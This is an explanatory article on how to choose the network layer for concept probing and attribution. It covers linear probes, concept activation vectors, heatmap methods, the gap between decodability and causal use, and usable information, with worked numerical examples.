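# Choosing the network layer at which to probe or attribute concepts

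## Layers, probes and attribution: what has to be chosen

Concept-based interpretability explains neural networks in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise, such as a striped texture, the colour yellow, a wheel or the truth of a statement. A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers and outputs a vector, called the layer's activation for that input. A concept rarely corresponds to a single pixel or word, so analysts look for it in the activations, and they must first choose which layer's activations to use.

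Probing and attribution both depend on the choice of layer. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a concept from the activations of one layer. Attribution divides a network's output into contributions from pixels, words or concepts that some layer represents. Large networks have dozens of layers, and there is no settled rule for choosing among them. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers typically follow a rule of thumb or train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that research on image recognition has mostly stayed near the output, where meaningful properties are more likely to appear. Staying near the output and keeping the best probe can both mislead. The best probe shows where a concept is easiest to read, which is only one of the things an analyst may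 want to know.

### Cutting the network in two

Choosing a layer splits the network f into g, the part up to and including that layer, and h, everything after it. For an input x, the activation is g(x) and the network's output is f(x) = h(g(x)). The layer where g ends is called the split point. Moving it changes only which computations belong to g and which to h, so f stays the same.

In a convolutional network, the activation lies on a spatial grid. Each grid position holds one number per channel, and a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, examined ResNet-50, an image classifier whose input is 224 × 224 × 3 numbers. Its activation measures 28 × 28 × 512 partway through the network, 14 × 14 × 1024 later, and 7 × 7 × 2048 at the end of the convolutional part. The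 last of these has 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each, or 100,352 in all. An analyst can join these into one vector or, as Alain and Bengio did, pool each channel over the grid and keep 2,048 numbers. A probe on pooled activations takes less compute to train and is less prone to overfitting, but pooling discards the position of the pattern.

The receptive field of a grid position is the region of the image that can affect the numbers there. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, it measures 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. It grows faster when filters skip positions. If the first filter moves two pixels at a time, the receptive field is already 7 × 7 after two layers. Each grid position thus corresponds to a patch of the input, and many of the methods in Schwalbe's review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) rely on this to localise concepts.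 The correspondence becomes coarser with depth, as the patches grow and overlap.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Vision transformers treat fixed-size image patches as tokens, as Karayalçin (2026) explains in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. Each layer adds to these vectors instead of replacing them, and the running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions, ignoring normalisation:

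x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention carries information from one token's vector to another, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. A cut between two layers gives T vectors of length d, where T is the number of tokens and d stays the same throughout the network. Probes often take only one of these vectors, such as the last token's, so the analyst must choose a position as well as a layer. Receptive fields are also less informative in transformers, because after a single attention step a token's vector in a language model can depend on every token before it, and a patch's vector in a vision transformer can depend on the whole image.

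The equation f(x) = h(g(x)) holds only if all the information h uses passes through the cut. In a transformer, this means cutting the residual stream. An analyst can probe the output of a single attention block, but the residual stream also carries information around that block. ResNet-50 has similar bypass connections, and Alain and Bengio placed their probes after the additions where the bypasses rejoin the main path.

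### Reading a concept from one layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from the activations of one layer. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points along the network, since they take readings without changing the network's weights. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes w · a + b, where a is the activation and w and b are learned in training, and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. If the probe does well on new examples, the concept is linearly decodable at that layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that this performance depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, so researchers who claim that a concept is decodable should state the kind of probe they used.

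In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) represent a concept by a concept activation vector (CAV), which is the weight vector of a linear probe trained on that concept alone. To find the CAV for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The CAV is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Language researchers more often speak of probing and train one classifier on several labels at once, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

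A CAV can also be used to test how sensitive the zebra output is to the concept. If the activation of a zebra image x is moved a tiny distance along the CAV and h recomputes the output, the rate of change is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v, where v is the CAV at length 1 and ∇h is the gradient of the class output with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

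Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two striped images have the activations (7, 3) and (4, 7), while two plain ones have (3, 0) and (0, 4). The striped images average (5.5, 5) and the plain ones (1.5, 2). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The projection onto v is 7.4 for both striped images and 2.4 for both plain ones. A boundary at 4.9 separates the two groups perfectly, so the concept is decodable.

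Now suppose that the rest of the network computes the zebra output as

h(a₁, a₂) = 2 · max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 5) − a₁

and that four zebra images have the activations (5, 4), (4, 2), (2, 6) and (1, 2). In the first three, a₁ + a₂ exceeds 5, so the gradient is (1, 2) and S = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. In the last one the max term is zero, the gradient is (−1, 0), and S = −0.8. Three of the four derivatives are positive, which gives a TCAV score of 0.75. The score counts signs only, so a derivative of 0.01 would have counted as much as one of 2.

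When h is linear, as it is at the penultimate layer, its gradient is the same for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1. The score at that layer therefore does not measure how strong the effect is.

The same example shows how a concept can be decodable yet irrelevant to the output. If h were 3a₁ − 4a₂ instead, the activations would be the same, and the probe would still separate striped from plain images without error. But the directional derivative would be 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 for every image, so a step towards "striped" would not change the output.

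### Dividing an output among its inputs

A heatmap gives each pixel, patch or token one number for its contribution to an output. The oldest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. This gradient measures sensitivity, so a common variant multiplies it by the feature's value to get something closer to a contribution. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas for three other methods that recur in later sections.

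Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies each feature's average by the total change in that feature. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the incoming connections in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's sum.

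The two-neuron example can serve again, this time with a₁ and a₂ as the input features. For the zebra image at (5, 4), the output is 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. With (0, 0) as the reference, where the output is 0, the methods give:

| Method | Share of a₁ | Share of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.56 | 3.56 | 3 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule | 5 | 8 | 13 |

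Adding a₁ moves the output from 0 to −5 when it is added first, and from 0 to 3 when it is added after a₂. The Shapley value of a₁ is the average of these two changes, (−5 + 3)/2 = −1.

An attribution method conserves relevance if the contributions add up to the output. For methods with a reference input, they must add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the reference. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value conserve relevance by construction, but LRP generally does so only when the neurons have no constant terms. Here the constant −5 inside the max term receives −10 units of relevance, so the two features add up to 13 instead of 3.

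Conservation lets the analyst treat relevance as shares of a whole, but it does not determine the size of each share. In this example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same total but different values for both features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different methods can also give substantially different explanations of one prediction in real networks. In practice, analysts often choose a method based on how much computation it needs. Exact Shapley values require a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features, so analysts estimate them from samples. Integrated Gradients typically needs between 10 and 100 gradient evaluations, and LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

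Attribution to the input can be done in two steps. Chormai and colleagues first divide the output among concepts at the split point, then divide each concept's share among the pixels. Under certain conditions, adding up the concepts' shares at each pixel gives the ordinary heatmap, so an ordinary heatmap doesn't separate two concepts that act on the same pixels.

### Four questions that call for different tools

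An analyst who asks whether a network "has" the concept of stripes may mean any of four things.

| Question | Tool | Where a layer tends to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept decodable here? | Accuracy of a linear probe on new examples | Where a flat boundary separates the examples best |
| Does the network use it here? | Changing or removing the direction and measuring the output; the TCAV score as a cheaper indication | Where the later computation depends on that direction |
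| Where in the input does it lie? | A probe at each grid position, or attribution of the probe's score to the input | Where positions still correspond to small regions |
| How much does it add to the output? | Attribution of the output to the concept at the split point | Where the concept has a direction of its own |

People most often confuse whether a property can be decoded from a network's activations with whether the network uses it. Belinkov argues that because a probe is trained on the network's activations and not its output, the probe's accuracy shows a correlation and cannot establish that the network uses the property in its predictions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a probe for true and false statements and broke the activations down into thousands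 of features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features still reversed more answers than the probe-only features, but the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so its exact size is uncertain.

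The layer where a model uses information most can also differ from the layer where a probe reads it best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates image from text representations in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. At layer 5, where the effect peaked, accuracy on a navigation puzzle in plain text fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logic problems rose by 5.6. In another model, Liquid, the effect peaked at layer 27. In two further models, probes could read spatial information from the pathway that processes images for understanding, but removing the directions tested there did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern across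 layers in the speech model Qwen2-Audio. Replacing one component of its information about a speaker's emotion had almost no effect on the answer at layer 16, the largest effect at layer 20, and a weaker effect closer to the output.

A claim about use should also specify which output it concerns. In an exploratory test on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that exchanging whole activations at layer 20 partway through the model's written reasoning often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when no activations were exchanged.

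A class heatmap may not locate a concept in the input. A heatmap for "zebra" marks the pixels that affected the zebra output, and these need not be the striped ones. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that such maps show where the network focused but not what it focused on. To locate the concept, the analyst can attribute the probe's score instead of the class output, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does for language models, or apply the probe separately at each position of the layer's spatial grid. A shallow layer gives a finer map, but a complex concept may not be decodable there, so the analyst may have to use a deeper layer and lose some spatial detail.

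How much a concept adds to an output is different from how sensitive the output is to that concept. For the zebra image at (5, 4) and another at (0, 6), a small step towards "striped" raises the output at the same rate, 2. But the first activation extends 6.4 units along the striped direction and the second only 3.6. Gradient × input therefore attributes 12.8 to the concept in the first image and 7.2 in the second, while both images count equally towards the TCAV score.

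## What a heatmap over the input can and cannot show

An ordinary heatmap needs no concept labels or choice of layer, so an analyst should first check whether it can answer the question. It can often show where in an image the evidence lies, but it cannot separate two concepts that the network detects from the same pixels, because it gives each pixel only one score.

### One number per pixel

Suppose an image has P pixels and the network bases its output on K concepts at some split point. Write R_pk for the joint contribution of pixel p and concept k, which is the part of the output that pixel p adds by way of concept k. If a network recognises a basketball scene partly from the players' outfits, then R_pk for a pixel on a shirt is what that pixel adds through the "outfit" concept. These contributions form a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each concept. Adding up a column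 gives R_k, the concept's total contribution. Adding up a row gives

R_p = R_p1 + R_p2 + … + R_pK

which is the number that an ordinary heatmap shows at pixel p. The heatmap keeps P numbers out of P × K and loses P(K − 1). For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and four concepts, it shows 50,176 numbers and loses 150,528. Knowing the total for each concept would restore only K − 1 of them, which is three in this case.

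Summing the contributions of different concepts can also hide those of opposite sign. If one concept adds 5 at a pixel and another subtracts 5, the heatmap shows zero, as it would for a pixel the network ignores. Chormai and colleagues found signs of this in VGG16, an image classifier. They deleted image patches in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the network's output as it fell. A smaller area means the heatmap ranked the patches better. The full heatmap scored 5.97, while a heatmap restricted to the single most relevant direction in a middle layer scored 5.36, although it used far less of the activation. Chormai and colleagues suggest that negative signals in the full activation conceal mildly relevant features.

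The row sums equal the ordinary heatmap only if the concepts together account for everything that the later layers use. Chormai and colleagues ensure this by dividing the activation space into perpendicular subspaces that together fill it. An analyst who cares about only two concepts can count everything else as a third. The attributions of freely chosen concepts may not sum to the heatmap. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), whose method computes a map and an attribution for each labelled concept, warns against summing the attributions of related concepts such as "car" and "wheel".

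The sum also depends on the attribution method. With gradient × input, in a network made of piecewise linear parts, the joint contribution is

R_pk = (∂y/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂x_p) · x_p

where y is the output, h_k is the activation of concept k and x_p is the value of pixel p. By the chain rule, adding this up over all concepts gives (∂y/∂x_p) · x_p, which is gradient × input for the whole network. Piecewise linearity matters because ∂y/∂h_k then stays constant under small changes to the pixel. In other networks it would change too and bring in extra terms. LRP has the same property for a different reason: the activations fix its proportions in advance, so sending relevance back through each concept separately gives the same total as sending it all back at once.

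For Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the two-step calculation puts one compute-intensive step inside another. Chormai and colleagues therefore approximate each concept's relevance by a simple linear function before attributing it to the pixels. The contributions still add up to the output over the whole image if both parts of the network give zero for a zero input. At a single pixel, however, they generally don't add up to the value in the ordinary heatmap, which still has only one number per pixel.

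### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

Take a photograph of a yellow butterfly wing with dark dots and divide it into three patches: the middle of the wing, its edge, and a patch that is mostly leaf. Suppose the network detects yellow in the amounts 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and dots in the same amounts. Two classifiers compute their output from these amounts, added up over the patches:

colour classifier: 1.8 × yellow + 0.2 × dots

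texture classifier: 0.2 × yellow + 1.8 × dots

| Patch | Heatmap of either classifier | Colour classifier: yellow + dots | Texture classifier: yellow + dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the wing | 6 | 5.4 + 0.6 | 0.6 + 5.4 |
| Edge of the wing | 3 | 2.7 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 2.7 |
| Mostly leaf | 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 |
| Whole image | 10 | 9 + 1 | 1 + 9 |

The two classifiers have equal outputs and identical heatmaps, although one gets nine tenths of its output from colour and the other gets nine tenths from texture. A better attribution method would not reveal this difference. Each patch contributes independently of the others, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give exactly 6, 3 and 1 if the reference is a blank image. The full table for either classifier has six numbers, and the heatmap shows only three of them. The difference matters when the input changes. For a plain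 yellow wing of the same shape, the colour classifier gives 9 and the texture classifier gives 1.

The heatmaps match exactly because yellow and dots occur in the same proportion in every patch. If only the middle of the wing had dots, the texture classifier's heatmap would be more concentrated there. Real concepts seldom overlap exactly, and two real networks would usually produce somewhat different maps. But an analyst normally has one network and one map, and cannot tell from the map alone which of the two columns produced it.

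A heatmap is easier to interpret when concepts occupy different pixels, as the ball and the players do in a photograph of a basketball game. If each pixel serves only one concept, each row of the table has a single non-zero entry, and the heatmap shows that entry. The viewer can then identify the concept by looking at the photograph. Chormai and colleagues give such an example, in which VGG16's evidence for "basketball" separates into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

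Even then, an analyst can easily misjudge how much each concept contributes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a dog in which fur contributes more to the output "dog" than the eye does. The eye still stands out in the heatmap because its relevance falls on far fewer pixels. If fur contributed 10 units over 1,000 pixels and the eye 4 units over 20 pixels, each fur pixel would get 0.01 and each eye pixel 0.2. To compare the two, the analyst has to add up the relevance over each region instead of judging by brightness. And even when a heatmap shows that the ball matters, it does not show whether the network responds to the ball's orange colour, its round outline or its seams.

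### Why separate colour channels do not help

A digital photograph stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. Separate heatmaps for these three channels may not show whether a network uses colour, as a small calculation demonstrates.

Two detectors can compute different things and have identical heatmaps in all three colour channels. Suppose one pixel on the wing is yellow, with red, green and blue values (1, 1, 0), and its neighbour is black, part of a dot, with values (0, 0, 0). A yellow detector computes 0.5 × red + 0.5 × green − blue at each pixel and adds the two results. A dot detector subtracts the second pixel's brightness from the first's and multiplies the difference by 1.5, where brightness is the average of the three channels. Both detectors output 1. For both, gradient × input assigns 0.5 to the yellow pixel's red value, 0.5 to its green value and 0 to the other four values.

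This happens because a yellow pixel's brightness comes from the same red and green values as its colour. The blue value is zero, so it gets no relevance, even though the yellow detector is highly sensitive to it. The plain gradient would distinguish the two detectors, since the gradient for the blue value is −1 in one and 0.5 in the other. But in a large network the gradient is also a sum over everything the network computes from the pixel, and an analyst could separate these contributions only by knowing in advance what each detector does. Showing the colour channels separately gives three numbers per pixel, but each is still a sum over concepts.

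### Birds and faces

Achtibat and colleagues show the same problem in trained networks. Their method, concept relevance propagation, extends LRP by sending relevance back only through chosen channels of a layer, which gives a separate heatmap for each channel. They first found that ordinary heatmaps for a bird classifier almost always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. Such a map may show that the head matters for two species but not which property of the head distinguishes them.

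One of their examples is a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both mattered. The channel heatmaps suggest that colour was an important cue. They also show that a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's torso, contributed more than any other concept, whereas a viewer of the ordinary heatmap would probably have thought the head mattered most.

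Another network estimates people's ages from photographs. For three people it placed in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+, the ordinary heatmaps all highlight the area around the eyes. According to the concept-level analysis, the network responded to large irises in the child, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the young adult, and to wrinkles and tear sacs in the older person.

These are selected examples, and Achtibat and colleagues did not measure how often heatmaps for different classes coincide. They also chose the concept names themselves after looking at images in which each channel was most relevant, so a channel called "black eyes" might respond to any small dark circle. Still, the examples show that one highlighted region can correspond to quite different features, as expected from the arithmetic.

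### What people learn from "where" and "what"

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how much it matters to users that heatmaps show "where" but not "what". They recruited 1,150 participants online to predict a classifier's outputs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. Participants then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. The utility score was a group's accuracy divided by that of a group that had never seen an explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

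The first task used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Heatmaps improved people's predictions. With Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer, their accuracy reached 84.1% in the last round, compared with 62.9% without explanations. Heatmaps also helped, but less, in the second task, which used leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. In the third task, a standard ImageNet classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods improved people's predictions.

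Colin and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox images scored high on similarity with every method. The usual test of a heatmap's faithfulness, which measures how far the output drops when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict whether the heatmap would help people. These results fit the idea that people lacked information about what the network detected. But they come from only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how familiar the images were.

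Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks in *CRAFT* with explanations that added information that heatmaps lack. Their method finds recurring patterns in a network's activations and shows people example image crops for each pattern and a map of where it occurs.

| Task | Best utility with a heatmap | Utility with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.13 | 1.15 |
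| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most where heatmaps already worked well. For the foxes, people did no better with it than without any explanation, so showing people concepts does not guarantee that they will understand the decision. This result also counts against the idea that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they lacked information about "what". The patterns CRAFT found may not have been the ones that decided between the two foxes, or people may not have been able to learn the rule from 15 images.

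Two other experiments suggest that people can misread heatmaps even when the concepts lie in different places. Kim and colleagues trained networks on images with captions printed in them and asked 50 people whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. People who judged from heatmaps chose correctly 52% of the time, against 50% by chance, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Achtibat and colleagues asked people, 25 for each explanation method, whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a prediction. With concept relevance propagation and example images, people were right in 89% of the cases where the border had an influence and 73% of those where it had none. With Grad-CAM the figures were 75% and 53%, and with Integrated Gradients they were close to chance. The border did not overlap with the object, so this experiment shows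 that the richer explanations were easier to use but does not test whether they separate overlapping concepts.

Heatmaps may also draw attention away from properties that have no specific location in the image. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps more often named legs, tails, bellies and outlines as important, and less often colour and background. In the yellow wing example, this would push people towards naming a part of the wing rather than its colour, even if the classifier relied almost entirely on colour.

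Users notice the lack of detail too. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, who looked at mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. Ten of them found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird". Explanations that matched parts of the bird to typical examples were a favourite for fourteen users. The mock-ups can only show what people like, which is a poor guide to how well an explanation works. In Achtibat and colleagues' study, the participants who used Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate.

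*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. They helped more often with understanding the network, such as predicting its output, than with classifying the image. The choice of heatmap method had little influence, as one would expect if the main limit is the format that all these methods share.

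### Separating concepts by editing the input

An analyst can still often separate colour from texture without looking inside the network, by changing one of them in the input and leaving the other as it is. Turning the butterfly photograph grey removes the yellow. The colour classifier's output then falls from 10 to 1, and the texture classifier's only from 10 to 9. Scrambling the pixels within each patch breaks up the dots but keeps the yellow, and the two results are reversed.

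Editing one patch at a time can recover the lost table. Turning only the middle of the wing grey lowers the colour classifier's output by 5.4, which is the joint contribution of that patch and "yellow". This takes P × K edited images for P patches and K concepts. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so four concepts would require 784 runs of the network, which is practical for a single image.

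The edits are hard to make. The analyst has to think of the concept beforehand and find a way to change it without changing anything else. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes the colour, but it also makes yellow dots on a white wing almost disappear, because yellow is nearly as bright as white. Scrambling a photograph makes it unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall simply because the image is strange. Some networks also respond only when both concepts are present. If the output depended on the smaller of the two amounts, removing either concept would bring it to zero, and the two effects would add up to twice the original output.

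A generative model can make more natural edits. Achtibat and colleagues describe one such method, StylEx, which trains an image generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain. The generator changes one attribute of an image at a time, the analyst measures the effect on the classifier's output, and the pixels that change show where the attribute lies. The method requires training a generator for each classifier, and a person still has to interpret each attribute.

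### Attribution to something other than pixels

An image can be described as pixels or as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies capturing uniform areas and high frequencies capturing fine detail. Chormai and colleagues cite work that adds a "virtual layer" in front of the network to convert the input to frequencies and back. This leaves the network's output unchanged but allows it to be attributed to frequencies instead of pixels.

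Replacing the yellow and black pixels with their average and half their difference separates the two detectors whose colour-channel heatmaps were identical. This loses no information, because the average plus half the difference gives the first pixel, and the average minus half the difference gives the second. The yellow detector depends only on the average and the dot detector only on the difference, so all of each detector's relevance goes to that one quantity. In a strip of two pixels, the average and the difference are the only two frequencies.

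Frequencies work well here because an even colour and a regular pattern of dots differ in scale. They would be less useful for the bird's beak and eye, whose edges share many frequencies. Each frequency also extends over the whole image, so it tells the analyst more about which pattern is present but less about where it is. Calculating frequencies within small windows recovers some information about position but makes the frequencies less precise. For a concept such as "wheel", which can appear at any size and angle, no known conversion of this kind would provide a separate coordinate. Such concepts often become easier to read only after several layers.

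The limit therefore applies to any explanation that gives one number per pixel. Other methods that work only on inputs can avoid it if the analyst can edit the concept or knows a description of the input that isolates the concept.

### When a heatmap is enough

A heatmap is usually enough when the competing explanations point to different parts of the image. In the husky classifier, for example, relevance on the snow instead of the animal reveals the problem. Fel (2024) argues similarly in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps suffice to identify biases in simple settings but not to understand a network in complex ones.

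Watermarks are another case where heatmaps do fairly well. VGG16 partly recognises cartons by a watermark of Chinese characters that appears on many training photographs. Chormai and colleagues compared two ways of finding the images in which this happens. Grouping ordinary heatmaps by similarity scored 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one of their concept subspaces scored 0.909. They expect ordinary heatmaps to fall further behind when the watermark's position varies between images.

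A heatmap can correctly show that a region contributed to a prediction without showing whether the region was necessary for it. In a photograph of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues saw a heatmap highlight a band across the middle that contained a watermark. When they switched off up to 20 of the channels most relevant to that region, the network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark contributed to the prediction but was not necessary for it.

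Before computing anything, an analyst can list the candidate explanations and mark on a few images where the relevance would fall under each. A heatmap can help decide between "snow" and "animal" because they fall on different pixels. It cannot separate "yellow" from "dotted" when both describe the same wing. For those, the analyst needs either an edit that changes one without the other or a layer in which each has its own direction.

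## Why abstract concepts are easier to read in deeper layers, and simple ones often are not

The depth at which a concept can be read depends partly on how simple the concept is. Kim and colleagues trained CAVs at every layer of an image classifier and measured their accuracy on held-out images. CAVs for colours were accurate throughout the network, while CAVs for objects became more accurate towards the output. This result fitted the older view that early layers detect edges and similar patterns, which later layers combine into objects.

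Some concepts become harder to read in the last layers, and colour is readable even in an untrained network. Probing near the output therefore doesn't suit every concept, although the result seems to support that habit. What a layer does to its input helps explain these differences.

### What depth changes

A neuron can respond to a whole object only if its receptive field covers enough of it. In VGG16, a position in Conv4_3, the tenth of 13 convolutional layers, has a receptive field of 92 × 92 pixels. In Conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, it is 196 × 196 pixels, which covers most of a 224 × 224 image. A patch of snakeskin can fit in either receptive field, but a whole snake often fits only in the larger one.

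Depth also allows the network to combine features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, usually max(0, sum). One layer can detect edges, another can combine edges into arcs, and a later one can respond when arcs form a wheel. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of the pixels, which a linear probe on the pixels can already compute.

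As a network processes images, it discards some of the differences between them. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, which removes the exact position of a pattern, and max(0, sum) turns every negative sum into zero. Training influences which differences disappear, because a classifier has to give the same label to zebras of different sizes, in different positions and light. As these differences shrink, the activations of zebra images move closer together, and a flat boundary can separate them more easily from those of other animals. The same process makes it harder to read the zebra's position or the brightness of the scene from the activations.

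Colour needs little processing. The average amounts of red, green and blue in an image are weighted sums of its pixel values, so a linear probe can read them directly from the input. The colour of one object against a varied background is harder to read, because the probe must also separate the object's pixels from the rest.

### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

A layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation and has no other access to the image. It therefore cannot add any information about the image, and it may seem odd that probe accuracy rises with depth at all. In information theory, this limit is the data-processing inequality. If x is the input, g(x) the activation and C the concept label, then

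I(g(x); C) ≤ I(x; C)

where I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone who can predict the label from the activation can do equally well from the image, by computing g first.

This argument assumes an observer who can carry out any computation, but a linear probe on the pixels cannot compute g. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it, even though decryption adds no information.

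Xu and colleagues measure what a limited observer can learn by fixing a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes that output a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty about the concept C, given the activation A, is

H_V(C | A) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(c | a) that predictors f in V can reach

where f(c | a) is the probability that f gives to the correct label c after receiving the activation a. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predictors that ignore the activation:

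I_V(A → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | A)

For a yes-or-no concept present in half of the examples, H_V(C) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigned the correct label a probability of 0.8, the remaining uncertainty would be −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits and the usable information 0.68 bits. V-information can rise from one layer to the next when V is a limited set of predictors, but not when V contains every possible predictor, because it then equals mutual information.

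Later work has kept this resolution of the paradox. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that transforming the input cannot create new information, only make existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the rule that deterministic transformations cannot add information as one of three seeming paradoxes of information theory, and addresses all three with another measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn.

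Only a network's nonlinear steps can increase the information a linear probe can use. A weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can read nothing after a linear step that it couldn't read before it. Average pooling and the map from the penultimate layer to the class outputs are both linear, so with enough training examples, a linear probe can do no better after these steps than before them, and may do worse.

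More flexible probes can use more of the information in a layer, but they also need more data. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound for V-information that grows with the complexity of the set of predictors and shrinks with the number of examples. Measured accuracy can therefore also rise at a layer because the probe has fewer parameters to fit there, even if the concept is no easier to read in principle.

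### An example with two pixels

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each black (0) or white (1), with all four combinations equally common. Let the concept be "edge", meaning that the two pixels differ. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". The hidden layer has three neurons:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The class output is y = h₁, so the network reports whether the left pixel is white.

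| Pixels | Edge? | Hidden layer | Class output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

A linear probe on the pixels computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts "edge" if the result is above zero. Its results for the two images with an edge add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do its results for the two images without one. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second to be zero or negative. The totals are equal, so the probe must misclassify at least one of the four images.

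At the hidden layer, the probe h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5 gives 0.5 for both images with an edge and −0.5 for both without, so it makes no mistakes. The class output has two values, and each occurs once with an edge and once without, so no probe of any kind can do better than guessing from it.

| | Pixels | Hidden layer | Class output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with "edge" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
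| Information usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 75% | 100% | 50% |

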